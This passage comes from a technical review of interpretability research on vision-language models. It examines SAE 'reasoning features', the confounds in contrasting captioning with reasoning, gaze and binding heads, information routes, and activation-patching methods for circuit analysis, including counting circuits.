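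A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if the feature reached at least half of its highest strength on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that strength. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind before classifying each feature. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases.

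One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on an explanation of how to multiply 63 by 400 in two steps. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects step-by-step instructions with words such as "separately" and "individually". It was also active on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts, but not on a paraphrase of the multiplication text.

This example also shows why the verdicts are debatable. Planning how to pack china could count as simple reasoning. The paraphrase mentions that powers of ten make multiplication easier but leaves out the calculation of 63 times 400, which may be why the feature was inactive. A search for counterexamples will also tend to reject any feature that isn't perfectly selective. A useful check would be to run the procedure on a feature already known to track a logical operation.

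Ma and colleagues also strengthened the three top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. Accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The lowest score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though they describe the steering results as minimal changes or degradations. The edit, at twice the feature's maximum strength, may have disrupted the model's answers in general, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning either way.

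### Why sparsity favours a fixed cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. A word like "wait" adds roughly the same direction to the state every time, so an SAE needs only one of its few active features to describe it. The rest of the reasoning varies with the problem and the phrasing, and describing it could take many features.

For example, a state might consist of a cue with strength 3 and a varied part with length 4. The varied part is larger, but if it spreads evenly over 64 directions, its strength in each is only 4/√64 = 0.5. An SAE that discards everything below 1 keeps the cue and loses the whole varied part. Ma and colleagues assume that the strengths in these directions vary randomly, so a few exceed the threshold. By their formula, the SAE still recovers at most about 5% of the varied part's squared length, and less than 0.01% with 256 directions.

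They prove a similar result for SAEs that, like Zhou's, keep a fixed number of features. If the varied part spreads over 4,000 directions, such an SAE with 32 active features recovers at most 16% of it. With 1,000 directions, the limit rises to 55%. The loss therefore depends on how many directions reasoning spans inside the model. Zhou assumes that visual reasoning occupies a low-dimensional space, in which case much less would be lost.

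The argument also assumes that the dictionary has exactly one feature for each direction. A real SAE usually has many more features than the state has dimensions, and it could learn a single feature for a combination of directions that often occur together. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their tests and don't claim that it fully describes SAE training.

### What the tests leave open

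The original contrast was crude because worked mathematics solutions differ from general web text in subject, style and vocabulary. Features for style were therefore likely to fill the list of candidates. A better-matched comparison might have produced better candidates.

The models were also reading existing text, in pieces of at most 64 tokens, and did not have to solve anything. A feature that is active only while a model works out its own answer could have scored too low to become a candidate.

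Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time. As they acknowledge, the model's reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which would pass the tests alone, and some features could respond to both a cue and the reasoning that accompanies it. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against this way of selecting features than against the existence of reasoning features. Researchers studying VLMs would need to repeat the tests with images, for instance by adding "First, I need to" to a caption and checking whether a supposed visual reasoning feature activates.

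### Components that control length

The length of an answer can affect a model's state before the model starts writing. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) presents a method for estimating the length of a reasoning trace before it is generated. A trace can be long even when the question is trivial. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for 1 + 1 at primary-school level generates text about whether the question contains a trick.

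*Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025) reports that VLMs already tend to give longer answers to mathematics questions than to perception questions. Its training method sorts examples by the average length of the model's own answers, then teaches the model to begin with "Short Thinking:" or "Long Thinking:". Comparing the two modes in a model trained this way would confound differences in reasoning with differences in answer length and opening words.

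Bi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?*, tried to separate length from reasoning in InternVL and Qwen3-VL models. They labelled each question with whether thinking improved the model's accuracy and with the fewest tokens the model needed to answer correctly, then trained probes to predict both labels from the final layer. Linear probes predicted the labels better in the versions trained to think than in the ordinary ones.

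They then traced the two signals back to attention heads. The heads for length were mostly in lower layers, and the heads for reasoning and difficulty were in higher layers. Scaling the length heads' output changed answer length with little loss of accuracy. Scaling the reasoning heads shifted the balance between perception and reasoning and raised accuracy by up to 5.3%.

These interventions show that the two groups of heads have different effects, but the labels are related because harder questions tend to need more tokens. The length heads may still play a part in reasoning, even though the loss of accuracy was small. Xu and colleagues found that a model can often stop thinking much earlier without losing accuracy, so the omitted text may not have been necessary. A stricter test of the reasoning heads would fix the number of tokens and check whether scaling those heads still changes accuracy.

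A longer trace doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. In *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), Qwen3-VL models answered some questions correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it. Their traces on these questions were 1.12 to 1.41 times as long as average.

Earlier text can also change how a model uses an image. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), researchers replaced the image after the model had begun to reason. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking was 88.8% when they kept none of its earlier reasoning and 34.1% when they kept all of it. The retained text referred to the old image, so its content may have caused much of the drop. Repeating the test with unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

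### Changing wording, meaning and format separately

In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) kept the images the same and changed one aspect of the prompt at a time. They showed three VLMs pictures of dogs and asked, "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." At every layer, they trained a probe to identify the dog's breed from the last token's state. They then tested the same probes with different prompts, using only images for which the model gave the expected answers.

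| Change to the prompt | Expected answer | Result in LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| "image" to "picture", or "show" to "feature" | Still yes | Stable in layers 1–4, large drop in the middle layers, recovery in late layers |
| "animal" to "plane" | No instead of yes | Accuracy stays low in late layers |
| "yes or no" to "1 or 0" | 1 instead of yes | Accuracy rises in layers 12–15, then falls |

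They interpret these patterns as four stages, in which the model encodes the image in layers 1–4, combines it with the prompt's wording in layers 5–11, decides on an answer in layers 12–15 and prepares the required format from layer 16 onwards. LLaVA-Next showed a similar pattern. In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, wording began to matter at layer 2, and the stage they attribute to reasoning ran from about layer 10 to layer 20.

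The format change is the most useful for separating reasoning from output, because the model has to make the same judgment whether it writes "yes" or "1". A component that responds differently to the two prompts probably has more to do with the format than with the judgment. The "plane" question changes both the object to look for and the answer, so its effect is harder to interpret.

However, deciding whether a dog is an animal requires very little reasoning, and the probes predicted the breed, which the question doesn't ask about. A drop in accuracy means a probe trained on one prompt doesn't work on another. The breed could still be present in a different form, which could be checked by training probes on the new prompts. Yu and Lee also did not intervene on any layer, so they did not show that layers 12–15 make the decision.

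The effect of wording matters even if the four stages turn out to be wrong. Changing "show" to "feature" reduced probe accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. If changing one verb can affect the middle layers this much, the difference between a caption request and a reasoning question could easily produce a large contrast there without any reasoning.

### Controls for each difference

In their experiments on simple visual judgments, Xu and colleagues trained a probe on the question and answer choices without the image, to test whether the text alone was enough to predict the answer. Every patching prompt ended with an answer cue so that the next token would be the chosen letter. They counted uppercase and lowercase versions of a letter as the same choice. For the task with hidden shapes, they matched the control examples by question length.

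Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) propose another control in *Ablate-to-Validate* for models that generate extra internal tokens before answering. They replace the content of these tokens with zeros, random values or copies of the first token, and keep the prompt, the image and the number of tokens the same. If accuracy doesn't change, the tokens' content did not produce the benefit, which may have come from the additional length instead.

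Together, these methods and the tests by Ma and colleagues and by Yu and Lee suggest a control for each difference that a captioning contrast introduces.

| Difference | Control | Sign that the component tracks this difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction words | Use several wordings for both the question and the caption request | Its activity depends on the wording |
| Discourse words | Add them to captions, and rewrite the reasoning without them | It is active on the altered captions but not on the rewritten reasoning |
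| Length of the text | Compare the same number of tokens from each output, and pool over text tokens only | The difference disappears |
| Expected length | Ask for both short and long versions of the answer and the caption | It responds to the requested length in both tasks |
| Answer format | Change "yes or no" to "1 or 0", reorder the options, and add easy questions in the same format | It follows the format or letter, or is equally active on easy questions |

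Limiting both outputs to one word makes them match in length, but a one-word caption is hardly a description, and the model can't write out its reasoning. Replacing the caption with a simple question, such as one of VQA-Introspect's sub-questions, gives answers in the same format, but the experiment then no longer compares reasoning with captioning.

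## How captioning and reasoning use the image

To describe a picture, a VLM has to choose what to mention, put it in order, find each object in the image, avoid repeating itself and stop. Answering a hard question requires some of the same work, so captioning would not be a neutral baseline even if the caption and the answer matched in wording, length and format.

### Heads that follow the description

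Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, used comic strips to study how a VLM's attention moves through an image, because the panels have a clear order. They joined six panels into one image and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on. For each of the model's 1,152 attention heads, they measured the attention from the last prompt token to the panel in question. They averaged this over the six panels and 500 strips to get a "gaze score" for each head.

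A head scores 0.30 if it always puts 30% of its attention on the correct panel, but 0.05 if it spreads that 30% evenly over all six panels. The score also rises with total attention to the image, so a head that spreads 90% evenly over the panels would score 0.15 even though it favours no panel.

Gandikota and Bau call the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. Most are in layers 20–28. Although questions were used to find them, they also tracked the model's free descriptions. Their attention stayed on the first panel while the model described it, then moved to the second within a few tokens, and so on through the strip. When the model was prompted to describe the panels in reverse order, their attention moved from right to left.

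To test whether these heads control what the model describes, Gandikota and Bau forced all of the heads' image attention onto one panel and asked the model about the main event in the strip. A language model then judged which panel the answer described. By chance, the answer would match the chosen panel 16.7% of the time.

| Heads redirected | Answers that described the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
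| 100 random other heads from layers 20–35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

The control figure depends on how answers were scored and which control heads were used. An answer nearly identical to the one given without redirection counted as a miss, which lowers the score of heads that have little effect. When the control heads came from the lower-scoring half of all heads in the model, the figure rose to 38.6%, still less than half of the gaze heads' result.

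Gandikota and Bau also switched the target panel every 50 tokens during a description. The model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3, but their content usually followed the switches. A judge that did not know the schedule matched 71.1% of the segments to the target panel, compared with 16.4% for random heads. On COCO photographs, redirecting the gaze heads to an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the control.

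Not every VLM has gaze heads. Redirection reached 63–69% in Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, but at most 39% in two LLaVA models and 8% in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may form only when the vision encoder is trained together with the language model, but have not tested this under controlled conditions. A captioning baseline may therefore involve different mechanisms in different models.

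### Choosing the next object and stopping

A follow-up study by Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, examines how Qwen3-VL-8B decides where to look. They used strips of panels that each contain a shape and a letter. For the question "What is the letter inside the star?", activation patching revealed three groups of heads:

- **Binding heads** match the word "star" to the panel that contains one. There are 16, in layers 15–21, and they act at the token for the shape's name.
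- **Relay heads** carry the panel's location to the position where the answer will appear. There are also 16, mostly in layers 19–23.
- **Gaze heads** use the location to read the letter from the image. This search found 32, in layers 19–34, and 23 of them are among the 100 from the comic-strip study.

On this task, patching the queries of the smaller set of gaze heads moved the answer to the intended panel 74.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original 100. Gandikota and colleagues point out that reading letters is a narrow task, while describing a comic panel also involves colours, objects and mood.

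To list several items, such as the letter inside each heart, the model must also track how far it has got. Gandikota and colleagues tested whether it does this by counting its answers, storing the set of finished panels, or storing the last position it reached. They took a run in which the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4, and copied its state at the comma after the second letter into a run on another strip. That strip had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model had not yet written anything in that run.

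If the comma's copied state held a count of two, the model would skip two hearts and answer from panel 3. If it held a set containing panels 2 and 4, the model would answer from panel 1, and if it held a last position of 4, the model would answer from panel 6. With the state copied at layer 20, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The comma's state therefore seems to mark a place in the image, which the researchers call a cursor.

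The binding heads also help set the cursor, by finding the panel that matches the letter the model has just written. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the comma from attending to the last letter, the model wrote that letter again 67.8% of the time. Another group of heads affects whether the model ends the list. By patching the outputs of these heads, the researchers made finished lists continue in every case and unfinished lists stop in 96.8%.

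The experiments used lists because the order of an open-ended description is hard to control. Captioning may also use other mechanisms, but part of the result held for photographs. When the comma token could not attend to an object the model had already described, the model named that object again 79.6% of the time.

### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

These results suggest what would happen if a researcher subtracted captioning from a simple question about a named object. The table applies if the researcher averages over the prompt and the output.

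| Operation | In a caption | In "What is the letter inside the star?" | Likely result of subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a word in the prompt to a region | Rarely needed | Needed | Remains |
| Read what is in a region | Needed repeatedly | Needed once | Cancels or becomes negative |
| Keep track of what the model has said | Needed | Not needed for one letter | Becomes negative |
| Choose between another item and stopping | Needed repeatedly | Hardly needed | Becomes negative |

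Finding a named object, which requires little reasoning, is the operation most likely to remain, because the captioning prompt "Describe the image" does not name an object. Reading a region would mostly drop off the list of candidates, although the model needs it to answer.

The result also depends on which tokens the researcher includes. Binding heads act on the prompt when the model looks for a star and on the output when it writes a list. A contrast at the prompt tokens could therefore identify them as reasoning heads, while a contrast over the whole output might not.

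If the model thinks before answering, its reasoning may share even more components with captioning. To compare two halves of a picture, it might list the red circles one by one, using a cursor to track which ones it had already counted. If captions and reasoning traces use this cursor equally, subtracting captioning from reasoning will remove it, even though the model could count a circle twice without it.

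### Two routes from the image to the answer

Tasks can also differ in where the model keeps visual information. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two routes. In the direct route, the last token reads the information from the image tokens. In the text-mediated route, the question tokens first collect the information, and the last token reads it from them.

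To find out which route Qwen3-VL-4B normally uses, researchers asked it the same question about two pictures that called for different answers. In one run, they replaced the states of the question tokens at every layer with those from the other run, so that the image tokens supported one answer and the question tokens supported the other. The table shows how often the model gave the answer supported by the question tokens.

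| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

The model got object names directly from the image tokens but relied on the question's tokens for spatial relations. How it got an object's position depended on the kind of picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain more distracting objects, so the model may have to find the right one first.

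The prompt also affected which route the model used. The model named drawn shapes by the direct route when the prompt asked for a single word. When the prompt listed the possible answers, patching the question's tokens began to change the answer, so the text-mediated route was contributing. Rephrasing the question without changing the answer format did not change the route on any of the three tasks.

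Salazar and colleagues tested only short answers, not captioning or multi-step reasoning. Naming an object is probably the closest of their tasks to captioning. If captions mostly use the direct route, comparing them with multiple-choice reasoning questions will tend to pick out the heads that carry visual information into the question's tokens. Some of those heads would also be active on an easy multiple-choice question about a shape. Salazar and colleagues do not establish whether the processing at the question's tokens is reasoning or only gathers visual features.

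The routes can also replace each other. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the image, accuracy on naming objects did not fall, although the patching results show that the model normally uses this route. Similarly, Gandikota and colleagues' model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases when its gaze heads could not attend to the image, because earlier prompt tokens had also received information about the letter. When both paths were blocked, only 2.6% of answers remained correct. Removing part of the normal route may therefore do little harm, as with the backup heads in text-only models.

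### Why image tokens cannot reveal the task

The image tokens' independence from a later instruction follows from causal attention, which lets each position use only itself and earlier positions.

Suppose that two prompts are identical up to the last image token, at position *m*, and differ only after it. Let h(l, i) be the state at position *i* after layer *l*. Each layer computes

h(l + 1, i) = F(h(l, 1), …, h(l, i))

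where F is the same function in both runs. The inputs at positions 1 to *m* are identical. If the states at these positions are also identical after one layer, they must be identical after the next, because nothing beyond position *m* enters the calculation. They are therefore identical at every layer.

The result holds when image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, as in Gemma-3. It also holds for Qwen3-VL, which adds more image features in its first three decoder layers, because these features are the same in both runs.

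For any SAE feature, its strength at the image tokens is then a function f of the picture *x* alone. The contrast between the two tasks becomes

average of f(x) over the reasoning pictures − average of f(x) over the captioning pictures

The model's task does not affect this difference. The difference is exactly zero if both tasks use the same pictures, and otherwise it measures how the pictures differ.

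For example, a feature might average 0.8 on pictures with a panel of coloured tiles and 0.1 on other pictures. If half of the reasoning pictures contain a panel and none of the captioning pictures do, the averages are 0.45 and 0.1, and the feature looks 0.35 more active during reasoning. If the model instead captioned the first set and reasoned about the second, the difference would be −0.35.

The argument fails in several situations:

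- The instruction comes before the image, or an earlier system message differs between the tasks.
- The model lets image tokens attend to later text, or its vision encoder receives the question.
- The two runs process the picture differently, for example at different resolutions.
- The model zooms in while reasoning and receives the enlarged region as a new image. The tokens of the new image can depend on the question, although those of the original cannot.

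A researcher can check this by running both prompts on one picture and comparing the image-token states, which should match up to rounding error.

### The image tokens in the grid study

The argument applies to the grid study, where the prompt template put a fixed system message first, then the image, then the question. Zhou rescaled the selected features only at the image tokens, so for a given picture the edit at layer 21 was the same whatever the question asked. Zhou says this restriction isolates visual reasoning from language modelling. It does keep the edit away from the text, but it also limits the edit to states that cannot reflect the question.

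The generator draws a scene before it chooses the question, so the pictures should be similar across task types, except for the pattern questions, which show a panel of tiles. Some differences may remain because the generator adjusts the number of objects for difficulty and redraws unsuitable combinations.

For those six types, Zhou's layer-21 probe could get little information about the task from the image tokens, so most of what it used must have come from the text. The probe's success is therefore a poor reason to edit the image tokens at that layer.

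The formula for selecting features doesn't specify which tokens it covers. If it covers only image tokens, the Pattern set consists of features that detect something about pictures with tile panels. If it also covers text tokens, the set may include features for the wording of pattern questions. The edit would change those wording features only where they are also active on the image.

The Global set is harder to explain. If Zhou had compared reasoning with captioning on the same pictures, every feature would have scored zero at the image tokens and none would have passed the threshold of 1.5. That comparison could have produced a Global set only if Zhou used different pictures or included the text tokens.

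The edits changed many answers, so later layers probably use something the edits altered. Gaze heads read from the image tokens at about this depth, and removing a feature for tile colours there could easily change the answer to a question about those colours. Such a change would show that the feature is part of the visual information the model reasons about, but not that it carries out the reasoning.

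### Heads that respond to caption requests

Because both tasks use the same picture, a contrast between them has to look at the text positions. *CAI* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this at the last prompt token to reduce the number of objects that VLMs invent. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, across 1,000 COCO photographs, a caption request increased this token's attention to the image in about 66% of heads and 30 of 32 layers, compared with another question about the same photograph. *CAST*, a later version of the work by Li and colleagues, reports that image tokens received 31.4% of the attention with ordinary queries and 43–47% with caption requests. By this measure, captioning draws more attention to the image than answering a question does, which makes it an odd choice for a baseline meant to have little visual activity.

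To find the heads that respond most distinctively to caption requests, they trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish these requests from questions in LLaVA-Instruct's "complex reasoning" subset. They used 1,000 questions, each paired with a caption request for the same image. This directly compares captioning with questions labelled as complex reasoning, although the purpose was different.

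Before training the classifiers, they blocked the last token's attention to the text. Otherwise, a head could have copied information from the instruction's words, making the two classes easy to tell apart. With the text blocked, a head's output is a weighted average of information from the image tokens only. Because those tokens have the same states in both runs, any difference in the output must come from the attention weights.

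Blocking the text also rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose that an image has two tokens:

| Prompt | Attention to image token 1 | To image token 2 | To the text | Image weights after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption request | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Question A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Question B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

The classifier cannot distinguish the caption request from question A, although the caption request produces four times as much attention to the image. It may be able to distinguish question B, which produces a different distribution of attention. The classifiers therefore measure where in the image a head attends, and don't directly measure the increase in visual attention that motivated the method.

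The instruction can still influence this, because the last token has usually collected information from the text in earlier layers. A question about luggage may direct an attention head to the suitcases, while a caption request may spread the head's attention more widely. The classifier may also detect the wording of the caption request, which is the same in every caption example, while the questions vary. If the block applied in all layers, the last token would receive no information from the instruction. The remaining clues would be the token's own identity and its distance from the image, which reveals the length of the prompt.

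To steer the model, Li and colleagues used the heads' normal outputs, with attention to the text restored. They averaged how these outputs changed when a caption request replaced the question, multiplied that average change by 1.5 and added it to the 100 heads with the most accurate classifiers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether objects are present, from 81.4% to 87.5%. They chose the strength and the number of heads on POPE itself, so that gain may be somewhat overstated. But the CAI version also improved on 13 of the 14 perception and reasoning tasks in MME.

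A contrast that subtracts captioning from reasoning gives these heads' caption-related activity a negative score, yet strengthening that activity helped the model answer questions. A component that is less active during reasoning than during captioning may still be useful for reasoning, but a list of the highest positive differences will leave it out.

### Matching how widely the model looks

A model given the same picture for both tasks may use different parts of it. A caption usually covers much of the scene, while a question may concern one object. The difference also changes from token to token. At the last prompt token, a model about to caption a comic strip may be attending to the first panel, while a question could direct it to the fifth. Comparing the two tasks at that token would then make a head that processes faces in the fifth panel look like a reasoning head.

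A more closely matched caption request would cover the same region as the question. For the earlier picture with three red circles on the left and two on the right, the request could be "Describe the red circles in both halves." The researcher could then record the gaze heads' attention and keep only the pairs where the heads attend to similar regions under both prompts.

Redirecting the gaze heads would be a stronger control. In a model where this works, a researcher could restrict the heads' attention to the same circles in both tasks and check which other components still differ. Timing would be harder to match, because a model writing a caption can attend to the circles one after another over dozens of tokens, while a model that answers "yes" without thinking has to gather information from all five before it writes its first word.

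## Defining a reasoning task for circuit analysis

Because a circuit is defined relative to a task, "visual reasoning" is too broad a behaviour to have one. "Which half of the picture has more red circles?" is a better starting point, but to study it with activation patching researchers need:

- pictures about which the model already answers correctly
- counterfactual pairs, which differ only in what decides the answer
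- a fixed position where the answer appears
- a numerical score for the answer
- a hypothesis about the intermediate results that lead to it

### Correct answers and counterfactual pairs

If the model gets a question wrong, there is no successful behaviour for a circuit to explain. Salazar and colleagues therefore kept a pair of pictures only if the model answered correctly about both. For complex questions, this filter can remove most of the data. In the study by Xu and colleagues, only 7 to 36 of the 100 red-circle pairs would pass it when the model answers without thinking, and many of those could be lucky guesses.

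When the model generates a reasoning trace before answering, more pairs remain, but the traces vary in length, so the answer has no fixed position. The questions that most clearly require reasoning are therefore the hardest to turn into circuit tasks. Nikankin and colleagues chose simpler tasks partly because the open models of the time performed poorly on complex visual reasoning.

One way around this is to study a single step of the trace. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in text-only models. It pairs prompts that have the same format and length but differ in a fact or a rule, so that the model should write a different token at one step, for example when it selects a premise. For the red circles, that step could be writing the left half's count.

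The choice of counterfactual also determines which task the circuit is for. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods on text-only models, notes that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Suppose the options are "A: left" and "B: right". Exchanging the red and blue shapes can change the correct letter, and this finds components that carry information about the shapes. Exchanging the two options also changes the correct letter, but it finds components that match an answer to its letter.

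*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the picture fixed and changes whether the prompt asks the model to answer from the picture or from its prior knowledge of the object's colour. This comparison identifies components that help choose between the two sources. Asking a model to either caption a picture or answer a question about it is a similar design, but it lacks a pair of competing answers to score.

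### Scoring the answer

The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. If "left" has a logit of 5.0 and "right" has 3.0, the difference is 2.0, which makes "left" about 7.4 times as likely as "right". If patching changes the logits to 4.2 and 4.6, the difference becomes −0.4, a change of −2.4.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend including a score like this because most patching effects add up roughly linearly in logits. Probabilities exaggerate effects near the point where the answer flips. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference by 2 increases the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 12% if the difference starts at −4, but from 27% to 73% if it starts at −1.

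The choice of score can change which components look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tests factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, and compares the effect of patching at the last token of the subject's name with the effect at the name's middle tokens. When the corrupted prompt named a different subject, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large by probability but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When noise corrupted the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

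However, a logit difference compares only two answers. In one experiment, Salazar and colleagues replaced pictures of a single shape with noise, then restored the question tokens' states from the intact run. Asked where the shape was, the model ranked the correct direction above the other three in all 400 cases. But its top word was "center" in 399 of them, and a score based on probability showed a recovery of only 8%. The logit difference between "left" and "right" would not have revealed this, so recording the model's top word as well is useful.

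### Predicting an intermediate result

To decide which half has more red circles, a model might count each half and then compare the counts. Researchers can test this with two pictures that have the same final answer but different counts:

| Picture | Red circles on the left | Red circles on the right | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | Left |
| B | 1 | 0 | Left |

Suppose researchers think a certain state holds the left count, and they copy it from the run on picture B into the run on picture A. If they are right, the model now compares one circle on the left with two on the right and should answer "right", although neither picture alone gives that answer. If the state holds only the final answer, or the fact that the left half has one more circle, the model should still answer "left".

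The result is informative mainly if the answer changes. An unchanged answer of "left" could also mean that the state has no influence, or that the model can find the count elsewhere. Gandikota and colleagues used the same logic when they copied a comma's state between lists to distinguish a count from a place in the image.

Without such a hypothesis, patching can still show where the answer changes, but not which step of the reasoning happens there.

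### Giving captioning a fixed answer

A free description meets few of these requirements. A picture has many good captions, and one might mention a red circle at the third word while another mentions it at the thirtieth. If the researcher repaints the circle blue, the model may also reorder its sentences or stop mentioning the circle. The researcher could score the probability of one complete caption, but that score would depend mostly on phrasing.

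Fixing the start of the model's reply solves part of the problem. After the prompt "Describe the image", the researcher starts the reply with "The circle is" and reads the logits for the next word. The score is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", and the counterfactual picture has a blue circle in the same place. Salazar and colleagues used a similar method for photographs, starting the reply with "It is a" so that the model would name an object directly. In a separate test with partly written answers, they found that information followed the same route from image to answer as before on all their tasks.

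The reasoning task can take the same form. After the question about the two halves, the reply could begin "The half with more red circles is the", followed by "left" or "right". Both tasks then require one word at a known position.

This tests only a small part of captioning, because the model no longer has to select what to mention or when to stop. The continuation also names the circle, so it may engage binding heads, which are rarely needed at the start of a response to an open caption request. A closer substitute would be to let the model write its own caption and cut it off just before a colour word. The same opening text would then have to suit both pictures.

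### The same question in text and in pictures

Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks that come close to meeting the requirements. Besides counting, the model had to solve arithmetic problems, name the colour of the object at a given position in a row, recall a fact about a person or landmark, and judge whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. Each task had a text version and an image version. The arithmetic images, for example, showed a calculation printed on a white background.

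They measured how well a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour by replacing everything outside it with activations from another prompt. If LD is the average logit difference, then

faithfulness = (LD with the circuit intact − LD with everything replaced) / (LD of the full model − LD with everything replaced)

If the full model scores 4, replacing every component gives −4, and keeping only the circuit gives 2.4, the faithfulness is (2.4 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.8, which was the threshold. The circuits that passed it contained on average 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images.

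The overlap between text and image circuits averaged 18% but varied widely by position. The circuits shared almost no components at the positions that held the text or image data. The overlap was 12% at the question and 38% at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

Two circuits can share few heads and neurons and still work similarly. Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the text and image circuits, measured faithfulness again, and compared the results with swaps of random components. Exchanging the parts that process the question, or the parts that produce the answer, had little effect, but exchanging the parts that process the data reduced faithfulness to the level of random components. Finding different components for captioning and reasoning would therefore not show that the model uses different operations for them.

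They also copied the image tokens' late-layer states, which resemble the corresponding text more closely, back into earlier layers. This raised accuracy on the image versions by 4.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between images and text. They chose the best-performing layers for each model and task, which probably inflates the gain. The same treatment of the text versions produced smaller gains in about 79% of cases, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

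The tasks meet some requirements only loosely. The researchers checked that the models scored well above chance, but Pixtral-12B solved only 22.7% of the arithmetic problems shown as images. If the failed problems remained in the data, Pixtral's circuit partly reflects how it produces wrong answers. The researchers also chose each counterfactual at random from prompts with a different answer. The counterfactual for a counting picture might show different objects in different places, and the circuit would then include components for recognising and locating objects as well as counting them.

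### Tracing a count through the model

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used more closely matched pairs. They drew black dots on a white background and added or removed dots without moving the others. The prompt asked for a number only, so the first word of the answer was the count. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave the correct count for 76% of these pictures, which had at most ten dots each.

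For 100 pairs of pictures, they copied states from one picture's run into the other's and recorded how often the answer changed to the first picture's count. Copying the image tokens had a strong effect up to about layer 15 of 28. After that, the effect fell sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. Copying the system prompt or question tokens had almost no effect. The count therefore seems to pass from the image tokens to the last token in layers 15–22, mostly bypassing the question tokens. This resembles the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects.

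Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same shift in influence from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the influence of the image tokens also fell, but the last prompt token did not take over. Che and colleagues suggest that this model's counting mechanism is underdeveloped. It counted only 24% of the dot pictures correctly, so there may have been little counting behaviour to trace.

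They then patched one attention head at a time and counted a head as important if it changed the logit difference by more than 0.05. By this measure, 43 of the 784 heads were important. However, the last head in their top 20 scores 0.054, so the other 23 would all have to fall in the narrow range between 0.05 and 0.054. They describe the scores in the top 20 as coming from ablation, so the count and the list may be based on different measurements.

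To interpret these heads, Che and colleagues developed HeadLens, which translates a single head's output into vocabulary tokens. They trained one translation per layer on the combined output of its heads, then applied it to each head separately. Two kinds of head appear to handle the count:

- **Routing heads** attend strongly to the image and pass on information about the objects. One in layer 19 puts 54% of its attention on the image.
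- **Aggregation heads** mostly read information that earlier layers have already gathered. The most important one, in layer 26, puts only 3% of its attention on the image, but the correct count is its top token 55% of the time.

HeadLens shows what a head's output resembles, and the patching scores show that the head matters, but neither shows that the head adds up the dots. Che and colleagues consider complete circuits too hard to isolate in models of this size, and they do not report whether the important heads alone can count when everything else is replaced. Their "counting circuit" is therefore a set of important heads, not a circuit in the stricter sense that Nikankin and colleagues tested.

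### What counting practice improved

Che and colleagues also trained the models on 8,000 pictures of dots and coloured polygons. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they trained selected layers to attend to the objects and sharpened the attention of important heads. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | Fine-tuning only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
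| SynReal | Counting in generated photographs | 73.5 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| PixMo-Count | Counting in real images | 58.8 | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| MMMU | Questions from many academic subjects | 54.9 | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| RealWorldQA | Questions about everyday scenes | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.1 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 57.3 | 58.1 | 58.3 |

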